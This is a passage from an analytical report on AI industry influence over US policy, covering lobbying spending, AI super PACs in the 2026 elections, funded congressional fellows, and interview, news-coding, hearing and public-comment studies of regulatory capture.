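Just over 300 companies, trade associations and non-profits reported lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022, and more than 1,000 did in 2025, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). The study was written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants Congress to regulate AI. The organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025 used 3,570 lobbyists, 26% of all those working in Washington. These totals include lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and they count in full a lobbyist who worked mainly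 on taxes and mentioned AI once.

Most of the clients do not develop AI. Software and services companies hired about 30% of businesses' lobbyists, and the rest worked for employers such as hospitals, banks, retailers and arms makers. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. If lobbyists are counted once for each client that hired them, companies and their trade groups made 5,016 hires, while other clients, including unions, universities and advocacy groups, made 1,094, or 18% of the total.

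Meta spends the most of any technology company. The table combines first-quarter figures that Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry, took from Issue One with second-quarter figures from Issue One's July analysis.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million | $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million | $9.4 million |
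| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $3.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million | $3.6 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | $2.6 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), which brings its nine-month total to about $19 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 22% more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the table shows only $4.4 million. One possible reason is double counting, since a company's own report normally includes its payments to outside lobbying firms, and adding those firms' reports would count that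 money twice.

Estimates for the whole industry have similar problems. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) estimated that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. Three months later, Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year before. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the reported record for the last quarter, so the method probably changed between the two analyses. Spending has clearly risen, but any precise growth rate is unreliable.

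None of these company totals is a figure for AI alone. Meta's $19 million also covers its lobbying on taxes, privacy and everything else. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company or its lobbying firm reports a single sum each quarter. It also reports:

- the general subject areas, from a fixed list;
- the particular bills or topics;
- the names of the lobbyists;
- the chambers of Congress and the agencies that they contacted.

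AI is not on the list of subject areas. Tanglis and O'Grady explain that filers choose another one, such as trade or defence, and mention AI in a free-text box. The Act does not require anyone to report whether they supported or opposed a bill, or which legislator they met. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 focused on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. A company that wanted to block the safety standards could list the same topics. Researchers therefore have to use letters, testimony or interviews to find out what a lobbyist wanted. Iowa, by contrast, has lobbyists declare on a public website whether each client is for or against a bill.

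Some of the most important contacts do not appear in lobbying filings. A person counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive who telephones the president need not register. Companies can also lobby bodies that the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not cover. Rich Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, runs a consulting firm that represents data-centre companies before the operator of a regional electricity market. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that such work does not appear in lobbying data. Glick's career is an example of the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies it regulates.

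The filings reveal a little more about priorities than about positions. Truthout reports that groups concerned with AI risk and civil rights have lobbied on biometric surveillance, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and election integrity, but on budgets far below the millions that a large defence contractor spends. Some of Meta's lobbying appears to concern harms from deployed products. Issue One alleges that the company tried to insert a clause in the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry legal immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. Issue One campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, and spending reports alone cannot confirm its account of private negotiations. If the account is right, Meta, the industry's biggest lobbying spender, used part of its budget on an issue unrelated to catastrophic risk.

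### Election money

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and federal rules that override state laws (preemption). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other large donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which supports stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

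*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Leading the Future follows a method cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. Donors build a very large fund, spend some of it to defeat candidates who favour rules the donors dislike, and reward allies in both parties. The method depends on fear, because a legislator who has seen a colleague lose may drop a bill even if no one spends money against it.

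The main test came in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher. Using federal election records, Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

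Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but the money may not have caused it. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat still went to a candidate who favours some regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores telling The Intercept afterwards that the spending by donors who wanted less regulation "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

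Both networks were more cautious in the general election. By late October, the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost, and that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day. Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

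AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures that Stan takes from the writer Molly White's tracker. In *Election results*, which covers cryptocurrency and AI money together, White found on election night that the super PACs had achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. But a committee can have a high success rate without changing any result if it backs candidates who are going to win anyway. The same committees put 28% of their primary money on the losing side, although they missed their aim outright in only 4 seats, which suggests that they did worse where they spent more.

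Meta, by contrast, was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections, the New York Times reported in February 2026. Its committees included the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate one for California. It also set up a committee to help Republicans, beginning in Texas, and one to help Democrats, beginning in Illinois. White's $79 million covers only seats in Congress, so it excludes this money. State legislatures have passed most American AI laws, and voters pay little attention to who sits in them, so the same sum could well matter more there than in a Senate race.

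Neither side's finances are fully public. Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Intercept analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. When a committee pays an intermediary, its reports may not show who did the work.

On the other side, Anthropic made two gifts totaling $40 million to Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Earle calls the recipient a super PAC, but Sledge describes a non-profit group linked to Public First and says that Anthropic barred it from using the money on elections. This condition has limited force because a group can spend Anthropic's money on advertising about legislation, which frees other donors' money to help candidates. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee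 that supported Bores.

Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic wants regulation to hold back its competitors. The gifts are consistent with that suspicion, but they are equally consistent with Anthropic believing its own warnings.

### Philanthropy and congressional fellows

Philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risk have funded AI policy staff as well as campaigns. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was supporting such staff in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It did so through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits technical specialists and pays them while they work for the government.

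Critics told Politico that this network was drawing Congress's attention to speculative dangers and away from bias and other present harms, which would suit the leading AI companies. The funders had links to those companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda for its fellows and that they took their instructions from the offices they worked in. Few of those offices had anyone on staff who understood the technology, so they had their own reasons to accept help.

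Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also supported a group of AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association said the companies played no part in choosing or placing the fellows. Any concern that funding biases fellows' advice applies to both programmes.

A fellow may help choose witnesses, draft a senator's questions and decide which briefings to read. Fellowships are therefore a plausible way to influence the legislative agenda, and they cost little compared with spending $15 million on a primary. Lobbying totals do not include them, because a fellow works for the legislator rather than lobbying on a client's behalf.

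Politico established who paid and where the fellows worked, which is evidence that funders had a way to influence those offices, but not that the offices' priorities changed. A researcher could look for a change by comparing what offices asked about at hearings before and after a fellow arrived, alongside similar offices that never had one. Even then, an office that was already worried about catastrophe might have been more willing to take a fellow.

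### Comparing the sums

Public records show money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". In the most expensive AI race of the year, the side that wanted regulation spent more. Anthropic's $40 million is close to the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, and Anthropic spent more than OpenAI on lobbying in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has given hundreds of millions of dollars over the years to work on AI risk, though mostly for research rather than politics.

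His complaint is more accurate about ordinary lobbying. Meta and Alphabet together spent $22.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than six times as much as Anthropic. Business clients hired more than four times as many AI lobbyists as all other clients combined. Business clients don't all want the same thing, since the category includes newspaper groups that lobby for stricter copyright rules.

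The records show money on both sides of the debate over catastrophic risk. A wealthy company and a large foundation back efforts to address it, while investors and other companies spend heavily to resist new rules. Fairness has no comparable backer in these records. Neither election network has made discrimination in hiring or housing its main cause, and the preemption that Leading the Future wants could override state laws on discrimination as well as those on frontier models. Spending on fairness therefore appears lopsided, which gives some support to critics who think the issue has lost ground, although a shortage of donors does not necessarily mean a shortage of government attention.

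### From money and access to influence

Andreessen Horowitz appears in almost every kind of record. Its founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future, one of them sits on the president's science council, two of the firm's former partners took government jobs, and 42 lobbyists worked on AI for the firm in 2025. The firm's preferences are public and the records show the channels it uses, but they don't show whether any decision changed as a result.

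One difficulty is that politicians may choose advisers who already agree with them. NYU Stern's *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) quotes TIME as noting that Sacks had often spoken in favour of giving AI companies more freedom before he took office, which is good evidence that he already held this view. If Trump appointed him because they already agreed, someone with the same views and no investments would have given the same advice. Donors likewise tend to support candidates who already agree with them.

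Lobbying can also be a response to the threat of regulation. The surge in lobbying that POGO reported came while Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, by one count. Companies spend more when they feel threatened, so heavy lobbying may be a sign that an industry is losing. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, some lawmakers and lobbyists credited the industry's campaign with the lack of progress on AI legislation. Their opinion is some evidence, but lobbyists have an incentive to tell clients that lobbying works, and Congress fails to pass most bills whether or not anyone opposes them.

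Officials may also meet companies only to learn something. In *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that governments are so short of expertise that they often don't know what to ask. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project replied in the same debate that officials should collect information from companies but that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". The two positions are compatible in principle, but a visitor log or a lobbying report would look the same whether a company was answering an official's technical question or dictating a clause.

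Advisers with access can also be turned down. According to Michigan Public, the White House shelved the idea of an order against state AI laws the first few times Sacks proposed it. Trump signed one in December 2025. Sacks's persistence may have overcome the opposition, or Trump may have changed his mind for other reasons, such as the failure of a similar measure in Congress. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had also been lobbying for the same thing for months. The public record shows that Sacks proposed the order and Trump signed it, but little of what happened in between.

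Issue One alleges a more specific case of agenda-setting, in which the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying about child safety at a Senate hearing planned for July 2026. If this is true, child safety, a deployment harm, lost a day of national attention, and one of the two executives spared sat on the president's science council. Nobody is required to disclose asking a senator to excuse a witness, so evidence of such a request, and of the reasons for it, has to come from the people involved.

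## Interviews with policy experts and systematic coding of news reports

People who work on AI policy see dinners, private meetings and favours that never appear in lobbying reports. Researchers have interviewed some of these people and have also searched news reports for signs of industry influence. Both methods count opinions or articles, and a high count doesn't mean that companies got their way.

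### Seventeen interviews

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about US policy on general-purpose AI, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and six with people from US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The other four were with civil society experts in the European Union and the UK. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy. Interviewees could add to the table and said which entries mattered most in AI.

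Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews cited agenda-setting. Some described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. A UK think-tank expert described workshops at which companies presented their own view of which harms were important. An AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images left police, military and surveillance uses unexamined. The same researcher said companies treated demographic diversity in generated images as the main test of ethics, when it was a tiny part of the problem. If that is right, companies can influence which fairness problems officials consider, as well as how much attention fairness gets relative to other concerns. For example, an official may ask whether an image generator draws enough female doctors but never ask whether a hiring program rejects women.

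Advocacy, including private meetings, panels and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. An expert at a technical research organisation said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. This expert thought the strongest channel of influence was the impression that the whole industry agrees, which trade associations are well placed to give. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The hire may have helped, but a company that size might have got a second representative anyway.

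Academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers whom policymakers consult, came up in ten interviews. Companies fund laboratories and supply computing power that universities can't afford. Fairness researchers have these ties too. An AI ethics researcher asked a small group of corporate critics at a leading fairness conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

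Experts in nine interviews mentioned information management, which mostly means withholding facts. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Only one interviewee mentioned the opposite tactic, overwhelming officials with documents, which Wagner described in pollution regulation.

Experts in seven interviews were concerned about the influence of status. An employee of an EU think tank said politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another interviewee said executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and claim that anyone who really builds AI isn't afraid of it. In that example, status discourages concern about catastrophic risk. No interviewee suggested that officials see themselves as part of the AI industry, the way Kwak says bank regulators saw themselves as part of the banking industry.

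Media capture also came up in seven interviews. Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news organisations. But both congressional interviewees thought some outlets were strongly hostile to technology companies.

### What the experts feared

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and rules that put duties on businesses using general-purpose models but not on the models' developers. They also worried about enforcement. Grant-makers at a foundation recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and said enforcers had let such practices continue for years because they didn't understand them.

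Only three interviews touched on the best-known suspicion, that companies use regulation against competitors, and two of those experts doubted it. One, an economist, said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. This objection is fair for rivals at the frontier, but it doesn't apply to a small company that builds on someone else's open-weight model. The other expert said developers weren't trying to protect their markets because they had not yet turned AI into a successful business, a reason that was stronger in early 2024 than it is now.

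When companies did ask for regulation, interviewees gave different explanations of their motives. A policy analyst thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety. The former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

Experts also feared that regulation would over-emphasise some goals and neglect others. The foundation's grant-makers spoke of a "battle for the soul of AI regulation". Wei and colleagues do not report which goals the experts thought were getting the most emphasis. When asked what regulation should achieve, experts named preventing harm in 15 interviews, and fairness and equity in only three. But "harm" could cover a bioweapon or a wrongly refused mortgage, so these answers don't show whether experts thought catastrophic risk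 was drawing attention away from fairness.

Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. This is striking because they had little reason to understate companies' influence. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models, so these companies had no chance to dispute what interviewees said about them. Many interviewees worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention, and may have been inclined to see corporate influence as large.

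The counts are also rough. The researchers found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals from people they knew, so the sample doesn't represent the profession. Showing interviewees a list of mechanisms probably raised the totals, especially for a category as broad as agenda-setting. The counts for academic capture and information management differ by only one interview. The study covers only harmful influence by companies, so it leaves out good advice from industry and the philanthropists who pay for congressional fellows. The interviews took place a year before President Trump returned to office.

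### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, worked from news reports instead. A group of seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss articles about AI regulation, and also read research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. From this they built a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations (4 mechanisms);
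- conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door or an official's stake in a regulated company (3);
- market influence, such as recruiting small companies to oppose a rule (4);
- elusion of law, such as ignoring a law or retaliating against whistleblowers (6);
- epistemic and discourse influence, such as exaggerating what a technology can do or playing down its harms (10).

They applied the taxonomy to two sets of articles. The first was a random sample of 25 from 100 articles that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The researchers had collected those 100 because they dealt with capture.

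For the second, more systematic set, the team searched Google News for AI policy in the United States, the EU and the UK during three periods around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, chosen for the agency's reliability, with at least one of 17 terms in the headline, which left 683. They then selected 181 with relevant headlines by hand and sampled 75 of those.

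Two members of the team coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, which is difficult with 27 to choose from, and had at least one in common for another 44. For the other 35, they had none in common, even though both coders had helped to develop the taxonomy. One of these disagreements concerned a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and Helsing, a German defence start-up. One coder classed it as economic coercion of the government and the other did not. The team then restricted that label to explicit threats and dropped it from the article.

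The coders discussed every disagreement and left out mechanisms they couldn't agree on. This removes simple mistakes, such as one coder missing a passage, but doesn't show whether a different team would have reached the same result.

### How selection changes the result

The final count was 249 instances, 79 in the articles that experts chose and 170 in the Reuters sample. The industry looks very different in the two sets. The article counts in the table are calculated from the percentages that Birhane and colleagues report.

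| Mechanism or argument | Chosen by experts (25 articles) | Reuters sample (75 articles) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% (10) | 3% (2) | 12% |
| Revolving door | 24% (6) | 5% (4) | 10% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% (6) | 13% (10) | 16% |
| "Red tape" | 28% (7) | 11% (8) | 15% |

If chance alone had divided the 12 lobbying articles between the two sets, the probability of ten or more being among the experts' 25 would have been about 1 in 100,000. The gap comes from how people chose the articles. The combined figure of 12% is no more reliable, because it depends on how many articles came from each set. If the team had taken 75 articles from the experts and 25 from Reuters, lobbying would have appeared in about 31% of them.

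These percentages do not estimate how common lobbying is. Experts share an article because it reveals something about lobbying, and Reuters seldom reports on lobbying because most of it is routine. Few of the 1,000 or more organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025 made the news for it.

The Reuters sample is slanted towards stories about large companies in legal trouble, because a headline qualified if it contained "antitrust", "CEO" or the name of a company such as Google, but not if it contained only "discrimination" or "deepfake". This may help explain why elusion of law, which includes alleged breaches of antitrust law, was the most frequent category apart from discourse.

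The coders found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles (85%), partly because the taxonomy is so broad. An executive's public complaint that a rule is unfair can count as "playing victim", and a company that breaks copyright law counts even if it never spoke to a regulator. Few of these instances would meet Carpenter's standard for proving capture.

Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That may be good advice, but their data can't support it, because a count of reported tactics doesn't show how often the tactics worked.

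### The arguments in the articles

In 49 of the 100 articles, the coders also found an argument used to justify what a company or government was doing. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape, appeals to the national interest (such as winning the AI race), and competitiveness, which appeared in 12 articles. Governments made some of these arguments themselves. In eight articles, the competitiveness argument appeared alongside a government adopting the industry's view.

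The team sorted the arguments into 11 groups, all of which favour less regulation, later regulation or self-regulation, and none of which is a warning of catastrophe. This fits the suspicion that industry uses talk of innovation to block rules, but does not support the suspicion that it uses fear to obtain them.

The method was much more likely to detect companies playing down risks than exaggerating them. The taxonomy has a label for playing down risks but none for exaggerating them, unless a coder treats a frightening prediction as hype. The coding could therefore have missed a company's argument for strict licensing on the grounds that AI might kill millions. The lack of catastrophe arguments in the results is weak evidence that companies rarely use them.

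The Reuters articles from early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, compared with about two in the earlier periods. Companies may have become more aggressive. Reporters may also have written more about deregulation because politicians were talking about it more.

### Whom journalists quote

How often journalists quote companies would be one sign of whether companies influence policy through the news. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* discusses a 2018 study of UK media, in which nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examines three months of the New York Times. *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* covers 777 articles from five Indonesian news sites, and *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* (Lüders,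 Promies and colleagues) covers 905 articles on text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines.

| Study | Coverage | Sources from business | Sources from academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | UK, 2018 | 33% | about 17% |
| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024 | 67% (technology companies only) | not listed separately |
| *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* | Indonesia, January–June 2024 | 56% | 13% |
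| Lüders and colleagues | Germany, November 2022–April 2024 | 30% | 30% |

Business was the largest group everywhere, but in Germany it led scientists by only three people out of 1,247. Germany is therefore an exception to the claim that industry dominates AI news, although developers still had an advantage there. Among quoted people with relevant expertise, about 41% had experience of building AI, 20% could explain independently how it works, and a further 25% offered ethical judgements. German news quoted plenty of scientists, but many of them discussed the consequences of AI, while its developers explained how it works.

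Barakat also found that the New York Times tended to call industry insiders "experts" when describing what a technology could do, and to cast academics and campaigners as sceptics. This could lead readers to think that companies know the facts about a technology while everyone else has worries about it.

A much larger study counted the organisations named in newspaper articles, whether or not the articles quoted anyone from them. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’*, used a language model to process 37,954 articles from eight newspapers in Italy, Spain, the UK and the United States. Companies appeared in 88% of the articles, academic institutions in 50%, non-governmental organisations in 32% and trade unions in under 4%. The Guardian named a union in 9.7% of its articles, compared with 2.7% for The Times.

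A news article can mention a company without endorsing it. For example, an article about a lawsuit against OpenAI has to name OpenAI, even if it quotes only the people suing. In the Guardian, the New York Times and the Washington Post, the average tone was slightly negative towards companies and business groups and slightly positive towards academics. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* likewise describes research on three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil that found more critical coverage than earlier work had suggested.

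None of these studies counts how often quoted executives talked about catastrophe, discrimination or open-weight models. An executive who announces a new product gets news coverage but doesn't necessarily affect what regulators worry about. Executives also disagree with each other, so a large industry share of the coverage could mean more warnings or more reassurance.

The German study comes closest to linking news sources with priorities. In March 2023, researchers and executives, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Until then, German newspapers had mostly quoted people who used chatbots or were affected by them. In April, people who build AI made up 35% of those quoted, people offering ethical judgements 18%, and users and affected people 15%. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter made journalists look for expert assessments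 of a possibly dangerous technology. The timing fits this explanation, but the shift didn't last, and one month is too little to rule out other causes.

### Agreement between the two methods

Interviewees and news coders both reported companies trying to control the terms of the discussion more often than they reported donations or the revolving door. Both also reported the same arguments about innovation and foreign competition, and more pressure to weaken rules than to tighten them. This agreement strengthens the evidence that companies use these tactics.

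The agreement is weaker evidence because the methods are not fully independent. Birhane and colleagues drew on earlier research, including the interview study, when they built their taxonomy. Interviewees also read the news, and one cited a campaign group's published finding that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Coders had more ways to record discourse than anything else, since 10 of the 27 mechanisms concern it.

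The two studies differ on lawbreaking. Coders of news reports often recorded companies ignoring or misreading existing law, but interviewees said little about enforcement, probably because no rules specific to general-purpose AI were yet in force. A regulator interested in copyright or privacy would learn more from the news reports.

Neither interviews nor news coding can establish that governments would have given fairness, or any other priority, more attention without industry influence. Suppose a company persuades a Senate office to spend a month on competition with China, and the office never looks at software that screens tenants. An interviewee who worked there could describe the meetings and what the office did next, but could only guess what it would have done otherwise. It might have worked on export controls or done nothing, rather than examine tenant screening. News coding is even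 less suited to this question because reporters don't cover hearings that committees never considered.

Neither Birhane and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues look at similar offices or bills that companies ignored, or follow one text through its drafts. Birhane and colleagues say that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drafted with industry participation, grew weaker at each stage until its human-rights protections were optional. An EU researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the compute threshold in the AI Act and widen its exemption for open-source models. Both claims are specific enough to check against the drafts and the companies' written requests.

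## Analyses of Senate hearings and public consultations

The US Senate publishes transcripts of its public hearings, and many agencies publish the letters they receive about planned policies. These records show what companies and others asked for at the time, so researchers don't have to rely on insiders' memories. They show much less about whether officials acted on those requests.

### Six hearings in the Senate

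*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. At six hearings, 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Three dealt with AI regulation in general, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". The study's own list of witnesses supports a weaker claim.

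| Witness's background, as Leach lists it | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology company | 8 |
| Research, with a current tie to the technology industry | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no listed tie to the industry | 4 |
| News companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Thirteen of the 21 witnesses had some connection to the industry, but only eight appeared purely as company representatives. (Leach's text also gives industry's share as ten of sixteen participants, which doesn't match the list.) More strikingly, no witness came from a union, a consumer group or a civil-rights organisation, so nobody was there to speak for tenants or job applicants whom software had rejected.

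Leach grouped passages from the testimony by theme and found three recurring beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are advancing the country's values by building it.

Senators repeated some of the witnesses' claims about AI's benefits without the caveats. Sam Altman told the first hearing that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added that OpenAI's current systems could not. At the second hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Academics also made large claims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion if anyone built it.

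These beliefs affected which remedies senators treated as realistic. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three witnesses at the second hearing, had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Blumenthal said at that hearing that he didn't think a pause would happen, and compared the AI industry to a gold rush. Christina Montgomery of IBM, by contrast, presented "precision regulation" as the sensible course, with rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. Rijul Gupta, who runs Deep Media, contrasted America's market-driven tradition with a state-driven Chinese approach and a rights-driven European one. In Leach's view, such contrasts make light regulation look like the natural American choice.

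Altman also said that new laws should not stop small companies, open-source developers or researchers from innovating. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI was not trying to shut out competitors, because senators were not considering a bill that day, so OpenAI lost nothing by the remark.

Leach describes executives stating these ideas and senators taking them up, but some of the quoted senators spoke before the quoted executives. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, while William Dally of Nvidia, whom Leach quotes using the same metaphor, didn't testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons contrasted Chinese and American values at the first hearing, before Dally or Gupta had testified about foreign competition. The senators may have picked up these ideas in private meetings with companies, or the executives may have been telling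 senators what they already believed.

The study is limited because Leach chose and labelled the passages alone and doesn't count how often each belief came up. Leach was also looking for industry-dominated framings from the start, so was more likely to notice them than, for example, a senator's scepticism. Calling the beliefs "(mis)understandings" assumes that they are at least partly wrong, although people may share a belief because the evidence supports it.

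Leach concludes that the hearings obscured existing harms such as discrimination and environmental damage. That may be true of those two harms, but the hearings on journalism and deepfakes were both about harm from AI already in use. The testimony also did not persuade the subcommittee's leaders to settle for precision regulation. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley were promoting their own framework for AI legislation, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to obtain a licence, according to the law firm Mintz (2023).

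### The closed forums of 2023

Senators also took advice in private. Senator Chuck Schumer held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, with 165 guests in all, according to Fortune (2023). They included executives, investors, academics, trade unionists and campaigners.

The first session drew the most attention. CDIA, a trade association for companies that handle consumer data, used news accounts to compile a guest list, which included Altman, Bill Gates, Jensen Huang and Alex Karp of the defence contractor Palantir. The AI ethics expert Rumman Chowdhury and the technology critic Tristan Harris also attended. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* also lists Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, and the president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. Ryan-Mosely, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, judged that the list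 heavily favoured executives.

The balance of guests depended on the subject. VentureBeat reported that the 21 guests at the second session, on innovation, included the investors Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, but also Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the letter calling for a pause. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* describes the session on national security as perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Its guests came mostly from the technology and defence industries, alongside two civil-liberties groups and one union. They included Eric Schmidt, who had also attended the first session and was one of only two speakers to attend more than one.

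The forums had no public transcript, so researchers can't compare them with the hearings or tell which arguments senators challenged or ignored. Some senators complained that they could neither speak nor ask questions at the first forum. This format also gave more power to whoever chose the guests, because a senator interested in tenant screening, for example, couldn't raise it.

### What evidence commenters give US agencies

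Hearings and forums are by invitation, but anyone can write to a US agency that has proposed a rule or asked for information. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets on AI (the public files of such proposals and requests) at ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664 after removing 10,452 that were under two pages long, as well as duplicates and files they couldn't process. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, after checking its output against about 100 comments they had labelled by hand.

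This is a partial test of Wagner's theory of information capture. If companies were burying agencies in evidence, their comments should contain more of it than other people's. Tran and colleagues estimated how many citations to expect from each kind of commenter, after allowing for the length of the comment and for differences between organisations and between dockets. In plain numbers, their model amounts to

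expected citations = 4.01 × group ratio × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26.

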